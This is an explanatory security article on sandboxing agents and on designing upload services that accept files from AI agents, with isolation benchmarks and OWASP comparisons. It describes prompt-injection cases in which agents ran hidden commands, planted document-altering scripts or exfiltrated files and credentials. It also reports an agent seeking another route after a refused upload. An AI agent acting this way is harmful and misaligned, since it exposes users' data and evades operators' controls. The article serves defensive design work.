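The developers had set few restrictions because they saw the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before relying on an agent. But users could not have fixed the container, because the platform's operator controlled it.

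### Why approval and command filters failed

The GitHub assistant's developers argued that a user who tags an issue consents to whatever the assistant does next. The researchers showed that this consent may be uninformed. They used GitHub's text formatting to hide instructions in an issue that looked like an ordinary bug report on the page, but the assistant still read them. Reviewing the finished repair wouldn't have protected the server, because the assistant had already run the commands by then.

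The assistant's terminal tool accepted only commands on an allowlist, which the developers had chosen from the commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests. The tool also refused certain options and redirections. But some permitted utilities can start other programs through less familiar options, only some of which the developers had blocked. The filter also skipped its blocklist once a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to a permitted one.

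The developers had also relied on the company's existing cloud security, which protected ordinary applications. Its monitoring did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

### Whether agents have improved since

The IBM team did not report retesting either product. To judge newer agents, they reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose users share skills on ClawHub. Its layers of defence included allowlists of people who may message the agent, containers for its tools and VirusTotal scans of skills.

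But OpenClaw's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with its user's permissions. An injected instruction could in theory change the agent's settings or code and turn off its defences. The rules were also so complicated that users could weaken them by mistake. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw is still vulnerable, and that the danger of self-modification comes from the agent's power to act as its user rather than from a patchable bug.

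This is weak evidence about whether agents in general have improved, because it compares two hosted commercial products with one open-source personal assistant. The team justifies the comparison by saying that companies often copy or adapt open-source agents.

Coding agents also varied in whether they used a sandbox by default. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a study for the security firm NCC Group, found in May that Claude Code's command-line version ran without a sandbox by default. The desktop version of Cursor, another coding agent, used one by default on macOS.

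### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and devices. A program opens a file or sends data by making a system call to the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

Programs in an ordinary container use the host's kernel, which hides other programs and files from them and limits their memory and processor time. These restrictions confine a program that can only make ordinary requests. But if the program can exploit a flaw in the kernel, the attacker may be able to take over the host and every other container on it.

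gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This is a user-space kernel, meaning that it runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. It answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few calls can reach.

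Amazon's Firecracker starts a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own Linux kernel. Code that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it has to exploit Firecracker's few simulated devices or the host's virtualisation software. On Linux that software is part of the host's kernel, so a microVM reduces the attacker's access to the host's kernel but doesn't remove it.

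Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products with their default settings. They counted how many of 14 kernel features that past attacks have exploited were within reach of code in the sandbox:

| Product | Type | Features within reach |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 |
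| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 |

Two of the microVM products did no better than the container on this count. That doesn't make them equally dangerous, because an attack on a kernel feature in a microVM may compromise only the guest's kernel, while in Daytona it compromises the host's. The results also show that products of the same type can differ greatly. Firecracker's process could use only 55 system calls on the host and gVisor's 84, while the researchers found no system call filter on Daytona's containers.

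An operator who chooses strong isolation still has to check that the vendor installs security fixes. The version of Firecracker that E2B gave self-hosting customers, for example, had not changed for 399 days.

The main problems in IBM's tests were that the containers were allowed to contact the internet and that the GitHub assistant's container could read other projects' code. The researchers did not report exploiting a kernel flaw in either test. Stronger isolation, such as a microVM, would not have solved these problems if it had allowed the same network and storage access.

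### What the isolation costs

Published startup times differ widely because the studies measure different things. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) measured about 350 milliseconds. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports 2.4 seconds because it also counts the time to start a container inside the virtual machine.

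Moore and Zenla ran each system on the same computer with the container's files already downloaded, so their tests allow a direct comparison. Their company, Edera, sells a competing product.

| System | Startup time | Calculation speed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker (ordinary container) | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers (virtual machine) | 1.9 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | 184 |

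gVisor and Kata calculated as fast as an ordinary container. Moore and Zenla attribute Firecracker's low score to the way their setup assigned processors, so it probably doesn't reflect Firecracker in general.

gVisor was much slower when a program made many system calls. In a test with 10,000 requests to a web server, the reported time was 220 milliseconds for gVisor and 15 for Docker. The gap might have been smaller with a different configuration. gVisor's *Production guide* recommends a mode called KVM for the best speed on a physical machine, but Moore and Zenla used the default mode.

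The delay hardly matters for many agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and that sequential file reads took 20 to 40 percent longer. The language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would not have noticed the difference. The slower file access would matter more for a service that unpacks huge archives all day.

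Some software also fails in gVisor because gVisor's kernel doesn't reproduce Linux exactly. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents, and its engineers wrote on gVisor's blog in April 2026 that they had found and fixed problems affecting about 1.7 percent of their test cases.

An ordinary container may be enough for a machine that holds nothing valuable and opens only the company's own files. A well-maintained microVM or gVisor is worth the extra overhead if the machine opens strangers' files, especially if it also runs other customers' jobs.

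### Read-only images and non-executable storage

A container starts from an image, a stored set of files that includes its programs, libraries and settings. If the operator makes the image read-only, code in the container can't alter those files. In the attack on MONAI Label, the agents planted a file that Python loaded at its next start. A read-only image would block an attack like this, provided Python also ignored any folder the job could write to. IBM's team recommends small images without unnecessary tools or leftover sensitive files.

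The job still needs somewhere to put the upload and its results. The operator can mark that storage as non-executable, and Linux then won't start programs or load libraries from it. This is stronger than removing a file's execute permission, because somebody who controls the file can restore that permission but can't change the storage's setting without administrative rights. The setting has to cover every place the job can write to, including temporary folders, or the code can copy itself to one that allows execution.

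Non-executable storage, like removing the execute permission, does not stop an interpreter from reading a script. Linux will refuse to run a Python script directly from the upload folder, but it will start the Python interpreter from the image, and the interpreter can then run the script because the kernel treats the script only as data.

An operator can remove Python, PHP and command-line shells from a sandbox that only makes thumbnails. Some document programs have their own interpreters, for instance to run macros, and the operator has to turn those off separately. None of this works for a service meant to run Python on users' files.

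### Trend Micro's study of document services

The security firm Trend Micro studied services of that kind, which accept documents and run code to analyse them. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes two sandboxes that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The data analysis tool ran Python in a Docker container on OpenAI's servers. Canvas, a writing and coding feature, ran code in the user's browser with WebAssembly, a format that restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer.

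Park had ChatGPT write a Python script to the container's upload folder and run the script in the background. The script watched for new documents and changed their links. A user who uploaded a report, asked for a small edit and downloaded the result could have received a file with links to a phishing site. Making the folder non-executable would not have prevented this.

The sandbox kept the script away from OpenAI's other systems, but the user took the altered documents out of it. ChatGPT deleted the environment when the session ended, whereas data persisted on the platform in IBM's test. Still, a session could last several hours, and one instruction injected near the start could have affected every later document. Park recommends limiting background processes and checking for unexpected file changes.

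Park also found in June 2024 that an Excel file with a crafted link caused an error that the sandbox's web server didn't handle properly. OpenAI fixed this in December. Park warns that attackers could use such errors to crash services or deliver harmful content, but the test produced only an error message. The test shows that a malformed document can disrupt the software around a sandbox, but it doesn't show that this document could run code.

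### Blocking outbound traffic

In IBM's first test, the container itself opened the outbound connection for the reverse shell, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic would not have stopped it. A job that converts a document or makes a preview usually doesn't need the internet, so the simplest rule is to block all outbound traffic. The rule should cover DNS queries, because an attacker can hide data in them.

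Blocking egress can also help when an agent's own user gives it a harmful instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked routine but asked Claude Code to send stored cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so safeguards that look for text contradicting the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have stopped the leak.

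Some jobs need a network connection, for example to install a package. Operators commonly allow a short list of domains and block everything else. But an approved domain may offer more functions than the job needs.

Outside researchers showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had this problem. A malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic's own file service using the attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account. The allowlist permitted the traffic because Cowork needs that domain to work.

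Anthropic fixed this with a program that inspects requests to its service before they leave the sandbox and passes only those with the session's own token. An upload service should likewise restrict outgoing requests by account and action as well as by address. The intruders at Hugging Face similarly got data out through the site's own API.

### Short-lived credentials and disposal

A sandbox that needs a credential should get one that works only for the current job. For example, a job that fetches one document and saves one preview could get a token that permits only those two actions and expires after five minutes. In IBM's first test, a token limited to one repository would have kept the testers from reaching the other projects' code.

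Limiting what the token permits protects the service from the start. A short lifetime alone is not enough, because attackers as fast as the agents that found the MONAI Label flaw could do a lot with a broad token that lasts an hour.

As with Hugging Face's workers, leaving the credential with a program outside the sandbox is safer still. In Cowork's local version, the user's main credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, and Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's login.

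After each job, the service should destroy the sandbox and its writable storage, then start the next job from a clean copy. This would have prevented the leak between sessions on the agent-building platform. It would also have limited Park's script to a single document if the service had treated each document as a separate job. Destroying the sandbox doesn't affect anything that has already left it, so the service has to check the results and choose where to save them. Semantic Kernel's download function is an example of what can happen when the model chooses the location.

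Starting a new sandbox for each job can be slow if it has to download its software. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a start time of 17.4 seconds for a container with three large Python packages, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held them. The service can avoid most of this delay by restoring a snapshot for each job, which is a saved copy of a sandbox that has already started and loaded its software. Restoring a snapshot with one of the packages took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

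For 10,000 jobs a day, that would cut total waiting from roughly 48 hours to about one hour, although the snapshots held less software. Larger snapshots take longer to restore. gVisor's developers reported in November 2026 that they could restore a sandbox with two gibibytes of memory in 939 milliseconds from a slow disk, or 71 milliseconds if the host already had the data in memory. The operator has to take the snapshot before any user's file or secret enters the sandbox, or every later job will start with a copy of it.

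### The dispute over Claude Cowork

Developers and outside researchers sometimes disagree about what a sandbox should stop. On July 1, 2026, the security firm Armadin published an attack on Cowork for Windows, which at the time ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin gained root access inside the virtual machine and removed the limits on its network traffic.

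Armadin had reported the attack to Anthropic on March 20. Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer.

"Escape" here means breaking out of a smaller sandbox inside the virtual machine, which Armadin had entered from the computer itself. The report does not describe code in the virtual machine taking over the computer, which the virtual machine is mainly there to prevent. On that point Anthropic's reason is sound, since an attacker who can already run programs as the user can usually read the user's files without Cowork.

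Armadin's broader concern is that local virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, and that installing them on other employees' computers creates places where an intruder could hide, because security software has limited visibility into them. Anthropic acknowledges in its article on containment that security software on the computer can't inspect the virtual machine, and that the event logs it gives administrators are not the same as live monitoring.

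Both sides can be right, because the attack doesn't give an outsider a way into the computer but may help an intruder who is already there avoid detection. Armadin sells attack simulations and has an interest in making the finding sound serious, while Anthropic has an interest in keeping it off the list of vulnerabilities. Plaskett also found it hard to tell which coding agent behaviours developers intended and which they would accept as security flaws. A published list of what each sandbox does and doesn't protect against would prevent some of these disputes.

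A separate report that month concerned access from the virtual machine to the host, which matters more for uploaded files than access in the other direction. According to Techzine, code in Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac could reach files on the computer through a writable shared folder, and Anthropic classed the report as "informative".

Cowork now runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers by default, but Anthropic still offers local execution for existing desktop installations. Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall the Claude desktop application, which also removes the service that the attack used.

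## An upload service for agents, check by check

n8n, MONAI Label and AI Engine were each vulnerable because one function left out a check. A service is less likely to have such a gap if every upload goes through the same sequence. The design below is for a service that accepts files from AI agents, such as a company's inbox for reports and data tables.

```
receive(agent, destination, upload):
    require agent may send to destination
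    data = read upload, stopping at destination.max_bytes
    name = new random name

    in a sandbox without network access or credentials:
        type = identify(data)
        require type is in destination.allowed_types
        require structure(data, type) is valid and within limits
        require scan(data) finds nothing
        result = rebuild(data, type) if possible, otherwise data

    store result under name, where nothing can execute it
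    record name, type, agent and hash of result

open(name):
    copy the file into a new sandbox, run the job, destroy the sandbox
```

### Why the order matters

The service checks authorisation first so that it can refuse a request without reading the file. A valid login is not enough, because the agent may be using its owner's. Aikido, a security company, summarises OWASP's advice for agents as giving them separate identities, limiting their permissions to the task, and checking every action against policy.

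The service has to enforce the size limit before any step that reads the whole file. Antivirus engines may time out on very large files or skip them, according to VirusTotal's *Should I upload files larger than 650MBs*. If the service treats a missing scan result as a clean one, an attacker can avoid the scan by making the file bigger.

The service gives the file a random name before writing anything to disk, to keep the sender's filename out of the path. It then identifies the file's real type from its content because it needs the type to choose a parser. It checks the structure before scanning because a scanner also unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could overwhelm the scanner.

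The service scans each file before rebuilding it because rebuilding changes the file's hash, which would then no longer match a list of known malware. The company also needs to know if one of its agents is sending malware, even if rebuilding would have made the file harmless.

Validating, scanning and rebuilding all involve opening the file, so the pseudocode sandboxes these steps, as well as the job that finally uses the file. The scanning sandbox has no network access, so the scanner needs a local copy of its signatures. Scanning locally also avoids the data leaks that OWASP warns about when a service sends users' files to a public scanner.

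### What the checks cost

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a file of a few megabytes, except for the sandbox times, which come from the published tests of startup and snapshots.

| Step | Delay | Harmless files it may refuse or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Milliseconds | Files for a destination that nobody has approved yet |
| Limit size | None | Unusually large files |
| Assign a name | None | None, but links that use the old name will break |
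| Identify content | Milliseconds | Very short text files and rare formats |
| Validate structure | Milliseconds to seconds | Files from software that follows the format loosely |
| Scan | Seconds | Files that match a broad pattern by chance |
| Rebuild | Up to several seconds | Files that need macros, signatures or metadata |
| Store | Milliseconds | None |
| Open in isolation | About 0.3 to 2.4 seconds for each new sandbox | Files whose processing needs the network |

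Small error rates add up over several checks. If five checks each wrongly refuse 1 percent of harmless files, and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. A service with 10,000 harmless uploads a day would turn away about 490 of them.

An agent may look for another route after a refusal, as Claude did at Anthropic when an upload failed. The service should return a short reason and tell the agent to stop and ask its user. It can explain formatting errors in detail, but should say little about scan results, because an attacker's agent could use them to improve its next attempt. Limiting the number of attempts per agent also helps.

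### The agent's upload tool

The service can't tell whether an agent has picked the file its user meant to send. The upload tool has to limit that choice. In Semantic Kernel, the model could name any path on the host, whereas a safer tool accepts only two references:

```
upload(file = "file-12", destination = "finance-inbox")
```

The application, not the model, creates the file reference. When a user selects a file or the agent finishes a report, the application copies it to storage that the agent can't change, calculates its hash and assigns the reference. If an attacker injects an instruction to send an SSH key, the agent has no reference for the key and nowhere to enter its path. The agent could still copy a secret into a report, so the tool also has to restrict where it sends files.

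An administrator defines "finance-inbox" as a particular web address, account and credential. Fixing the address alone would not be enough, because files can go to an approved domain and still end up in an attacker's account, as happened in the attack on Claude Cowork.

For unusual uploads, the tool can ask a person. Auth0, which sells login software, recounts an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment. The manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment without checking it. The same could happen with an upload if the agent writes the approval request, so the application should fill in the details from the file itself:

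```
Send to:      Finance inbox, company account
File name:    april-budget.xlsm
Actual type:  Excel workbook containing macros
Size:         2.1 MB
Source:       Downloaded from a website today at 14:05
```

An agent might have described this file as a table of figures. The approval should apply to the file's hash, so that nobody can replace the file afterwards. Approval requests have to be rare, because people who see many of them approve almost all. If the destination never accepts the file's actual type, the tool should refuse the file without asking.

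### Limits on archives

A zip bomb is a small archive that expands to a huge amount of data. meziantou, in *Prevent Zip bombs in a .NET application*, notes that two common web servers limit requests to 30 MB by default, but that a 10 MB ZIP file can expand to 281 TB. Unpacking such a file fills the machine's memory or disk, which stops the service but does not run any code.

ZIP's usual compression method shrinks data by a factor of about 1,000 at most, so 10 MB would normally expand to no more than about 10 GB. The 10 MB file reaches 281 TB because many of its entries share the same compressed data. A limit on how far each entry may expand would therefore miss most of the total expansion.

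AWS's *Zip bomb attack* lists three things to control: the compression ratio, the total uncompressed size and the number of entries. The archive states the uncompressed size of each entry, but whoever made the archive can enter a false value. The service can use these values to refuse an archive early, but it also has to count the real bytes as it unpacks them. A Java example from SEI, a software engineering institute, stops when either the bytes or the entries exceed a limit. In simplified form:

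```
for each entry in the archive:
    add 1 to entries, and stop if entries > 1,000
    stop if the entry is a link or another archive
    for each block of data unpacked from the entry:
        add its size to total, and stop if total > 200 MB
```

With these limits, the service would stop unpacking the 281 TB file after less than a millionth of it. The limit on total unpacked size matters more than a ratio limit, which can stop some bombs sooner but also blocks harmless files that compress very well, such as long logs.

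The example refuses archives inside archives because each layer can multiply the size again. A service that has to accept them should count every layer towards the same total. The limits also apply to Word documents, which are ZIP archives. The service should ignore the folder paths in an archive and give each unpacked file a new name, or at least apply the canonical path check to each file. OWASP recommends not accepting ZIP files at all, which is the easiest solution for a service that only needs photos or tables.

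### Re-encoding images

A program re-encodes an image by decoding it into a grid of pixels and writing a new file from that grid. Like the tool that disarmed image polyglots, this drops metadata and anything attached to the picture. *Protect FileUpload Against Malicious File*, an older OWASP guide, notes that re-encoding also catches files that are not images, because the program can't decode them.

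The program should read the image's width and height before decoding it. An image of a single colour can take little space on disk but a lot of memory once decoded. At four bytes per pixel, an image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 10 GB of memory.

An attacker who knows which program will rewrite an image can choose pixels that produce the text of a short script in the new file. OWASP's claim that rewriting an image destroys any malicious content is therefore a little too strong. OWASP also suggests adding randomness, and small random changes to the pixels would make this attack much harder. Storing the image where nothing can execute it protects the server even if the script survives.

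Re-encoding a JPEG slightly reduces its quality. Cameras often record a photo's rotation in its metadata, so the program has to rotate the pixels before it discards the metadata. Re-encoding is unsuitable where the metadata or exact pixel values matter, as in many medical scans or photographs used as evidence.

### Rebuilding documents

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) applies the same idea to documents. For a Word file, a CDR program could work like this:

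1. Unpack the file within the archive limits.
2. Read the text, tables, styles and pictures.
3. Leave out everything else, including macros, embedded files and links that load outside content when the document opens.
4. Re-encode the pictures.
5. Write a new Word file from the remaining parts.

In a PDF, the program would also leave out scripts and attachments. CDR doesn't depend on malware signatures, because it removes macros whether or not anybody has seen them before. Bussell, writing for the CDR vendor Glasswall, says detection products miss threats in files for an average of 18 days. Glasswall has an interest in that figure, but CDR would be useful even if the real delay were much shorter.

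CDR can also break legitimate documents. A spreadsheet may need its macros to calculate a budget, and a digital signature on a contract no longer matches once the file has changed. The older OWASP guide is stricter and blocks Office and PDF files that contain active parts. Blocking is better when the sender can easily supply a simpler version, because no one then unknowingly receives a document with something important missing. CDR is more useful when the sender is a stranger or can't make changes. The service should tell the recipient what it removed.

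CDR keeps a document's text, including any instructions an attacker has written for an agent, so prompt injection can still work on an agent that reads the rebuilt document.

### A CSV file and a mislabelled program

Suppose an agent sends two files to an inbox for rainfall data, which accepts only CSV files of up to 5 MB. The file march.csv is harmless and contains 67 bytes:

```
date,station,rainfall_mm
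2026-03-01,north,4.2
2026-03-02,north,0.0
```

The other file, april.csv, is a 2.1 MB Linux program that the upload request declares as text/csv. The service refuses it at the fourth step, but the table also shows what the later steps would do if that check missed it.

| Step | march.csv | april.csv |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Pass | Pass, because the same agent sent it |
| Limit size | Pass | Pass |
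| Assign a name | Random name | Random name |
| Identify content | Pass as text | **Refuse**, because it has the magic bytes of a program |
| Validate structure | Pass, with three valid columns | Would refuse, because it is not valid text |
| Scan | Pass | Would probably pass if the program is new |
| Rebuild | Writes the same rows to a new file | Would fail, because there are no rows to write |
| Store | Saved | Could not start as a program from this storage |
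| Open in isolation | A sandboxed job draws a chart | Any code that ran could reach only the sandbox |

OWASP's *WSTG*, a website testing guide, uses CSV as an example of a file type that a service may expect. It rates checking the extension as low assurance and checking the content as high assurance. But a classifier may label a file as short as march.csv only as plain text. The service should still pass such a file to the structure check, which can apply a schema to its columns.

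That check would also catch a Python script named april.csv. The script is text, so it might pass identification, but its lines would not contain a date, a known station and a number.

Spreadsheet programs may treat a cell that begins with an equals, plus or minus sign as a formula, which could send data elsewhere when somebody opens the file. Rejecting all such cells would also reject temperatures below zero. The schema instead requires a number in some columns and a name from a list in others, so negative temperatures are still accepted.

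### How the design compares with OWASP's standards

OWASP's File Upload Cheat Sheet includes most of these steps, and its first choice for storage is a separate host. A later version of its list, copied on helium.sh, adds CDR for formats such as PDF and Word. The cheat sheet gives general advice, while OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* gives numbered requirements that a tester can check or a customer can put in a contract. The latest stable version of the ASVS, 5.0.0, came out in May 2025.

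The table summarizes the main upload requirements from *V5*, OWASP's chapter on file handling. Each requirement has a level from 1, the most basic, to 3, the strictest.

| Requirement | Number | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only files of a size that the application can handle | 5.2.1 | 1 |
| Check that the extension is expected and matches the contents | 5.2.2 | 1, and for all files from level 2 |
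| Stop files in public folders from running as server code | 5.3.1 | 1 |
| Build paths from trusted data, or strictly validate the sender's file name | 5.3.2 | 1 |
| Document the permitted types and sizes for each upload feature | 5.1.1 | 2 |
| Check the unpacked size and number of files before unpacking | 5.2.3 | 2 |
| Scan files from untrusted sources for malware | 5.4.3 | 2 |
| Limit the number and total size of each user's files | 5.2.4 | 3 |
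| Refuse archives with symbolic links, unless the application needs them | 5.2.5 | 3 |
| Refuse images with too many pixels | 5.2.6 | 3 |
| Ignore the sender's paths when unpacking | 5.3.3 | 3 |

Level 1 covers both steps of a classic web shell attack, writing the file and triggering it. A service could meet levels 1 and 2 and still not check archive paths, which was the flaw in MONAI Label. A service for agents should adopt the level 3 requirements on archives from the start, since they take little code. The limit on each user's files should also apply to each agent, because an agent can send thousands of files quickly.

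The chapter mentions image rewriting as one way to check content. It does not require CDR or a sandbox for opening files, so the design here is stricter on both points.

OWASP's guidance for agents deals more with what happens before the file arrives. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025) lists the main risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. An upload tool with fixed destinations follows this principle. A developer writing as akulakov finds most of OWASP's cheat sheet for agents familiar from web security, but notes that an agent with tools and network access can do much more damage than a web form.

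### Steps that real code leaves out

Programmers have had much of this advice for years but have often applied only part of it. *FUSE* (Lee, Wi and colleagues, 2020) tested 33 PHP web applications by trying to upload PHP scripts, JavaScript and two kinds of web page, disguised in 13 ways and in combinations of these. It found 30 new flaws, across 23 applications, that let an uploaded file run when someone visited its address. Fewer than half of the flaws allowed code execution on the server, because many of the files were web pages that ran in the visitor's browser.

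No two applications filtered files the same way. One blocked JavaScript files by their extension but accepted them when the extension had a capital letter. Four accepted all the test files undisguised, and six accepted a settings file that could make the server run other uploads as PHP.

Thirty of the 33 applications accepted files that could run under some conditions. In three of them, the researchers could upload a script but could not trigger it, because one application kept uploads in a database and the other two gave them addresses that an attacker could not guess. The applications have changed since 2020, but the result supports a storage rule that works even when the filter fails.

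The problem also occurs outside PHP. Oz and Acar received 19 CVE numbers for flaws in upload libraries and applications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. CERT's *IDS56-J. Prevent arbitrary file upload* warns that the upload settings in most Java frameworks don't protect adequately. A programmer who turns on a framework's list of allowed types may still have to check the file's contents separately.

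Language models now write much of this code, and two studies from 2026 found similar omissions. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 programming tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. They found 995 vulnerabilities in the resulting 567 pieces of Python, and 130 of these were unrestricted file uploads. Every tool produced some, with the fewest from Amazon CodeWhisperer (14) and the most from Claude 3 (23). The code usually checked the file's extension and sometimes cleaned up its name, but none of it put uploads in an isolated folder with restricted permissions.

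The figure of 130 is somewhat uncertain. The researchers used GPT-4o to find the upload flaws because their conventional analysis tool did not detect them, then checked the results by hand. They also gave the tools no information about the rest of the application, which might have handled storage. The finding about missing isolation is more reliable because they inspected the code themselves.

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, 2026) compared 411 code samples from nine open-weight models with 117 answers from Stack Overflow. The 31 tasks included handling an upload in three programming languages. About 41 percent of the models' upload samples checked the extension, and the same share limited the size. Only eight of the human answers handled uploads; one checked the extension and none limited the size. Few samples from either source checked the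 type, name and size together.

One model wrote the comment "Create a secure file path" above a line that only joined the sender's file name to the upload folder. Rashidi's software searched the code for patterns and did not test whether a check worked, so the real share of effective checks may be lower.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, and neither included security requirements in its upload tasks. Newer models and better instructions would probably produce safer code. In a separate test, Rashidi asked models to repair code with known vulnerabilities. The models fixed the code in 77 percent of 131 attempts, but in only two of seven attempts to fix a path traversal flaw in Python. In 16 percent of all attempts, the model removed the dangerous pattern without adding the right defence.

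A team that asks a model to write an upload service should therefore list each step in the request, then test the finished service with files that each step should reject. A harmless test program renamed as a CSV file would show whether the service identifies files by their content, and an archive that unpacks to slightly more than the size limit would show whether it counts bytes while unpacking.
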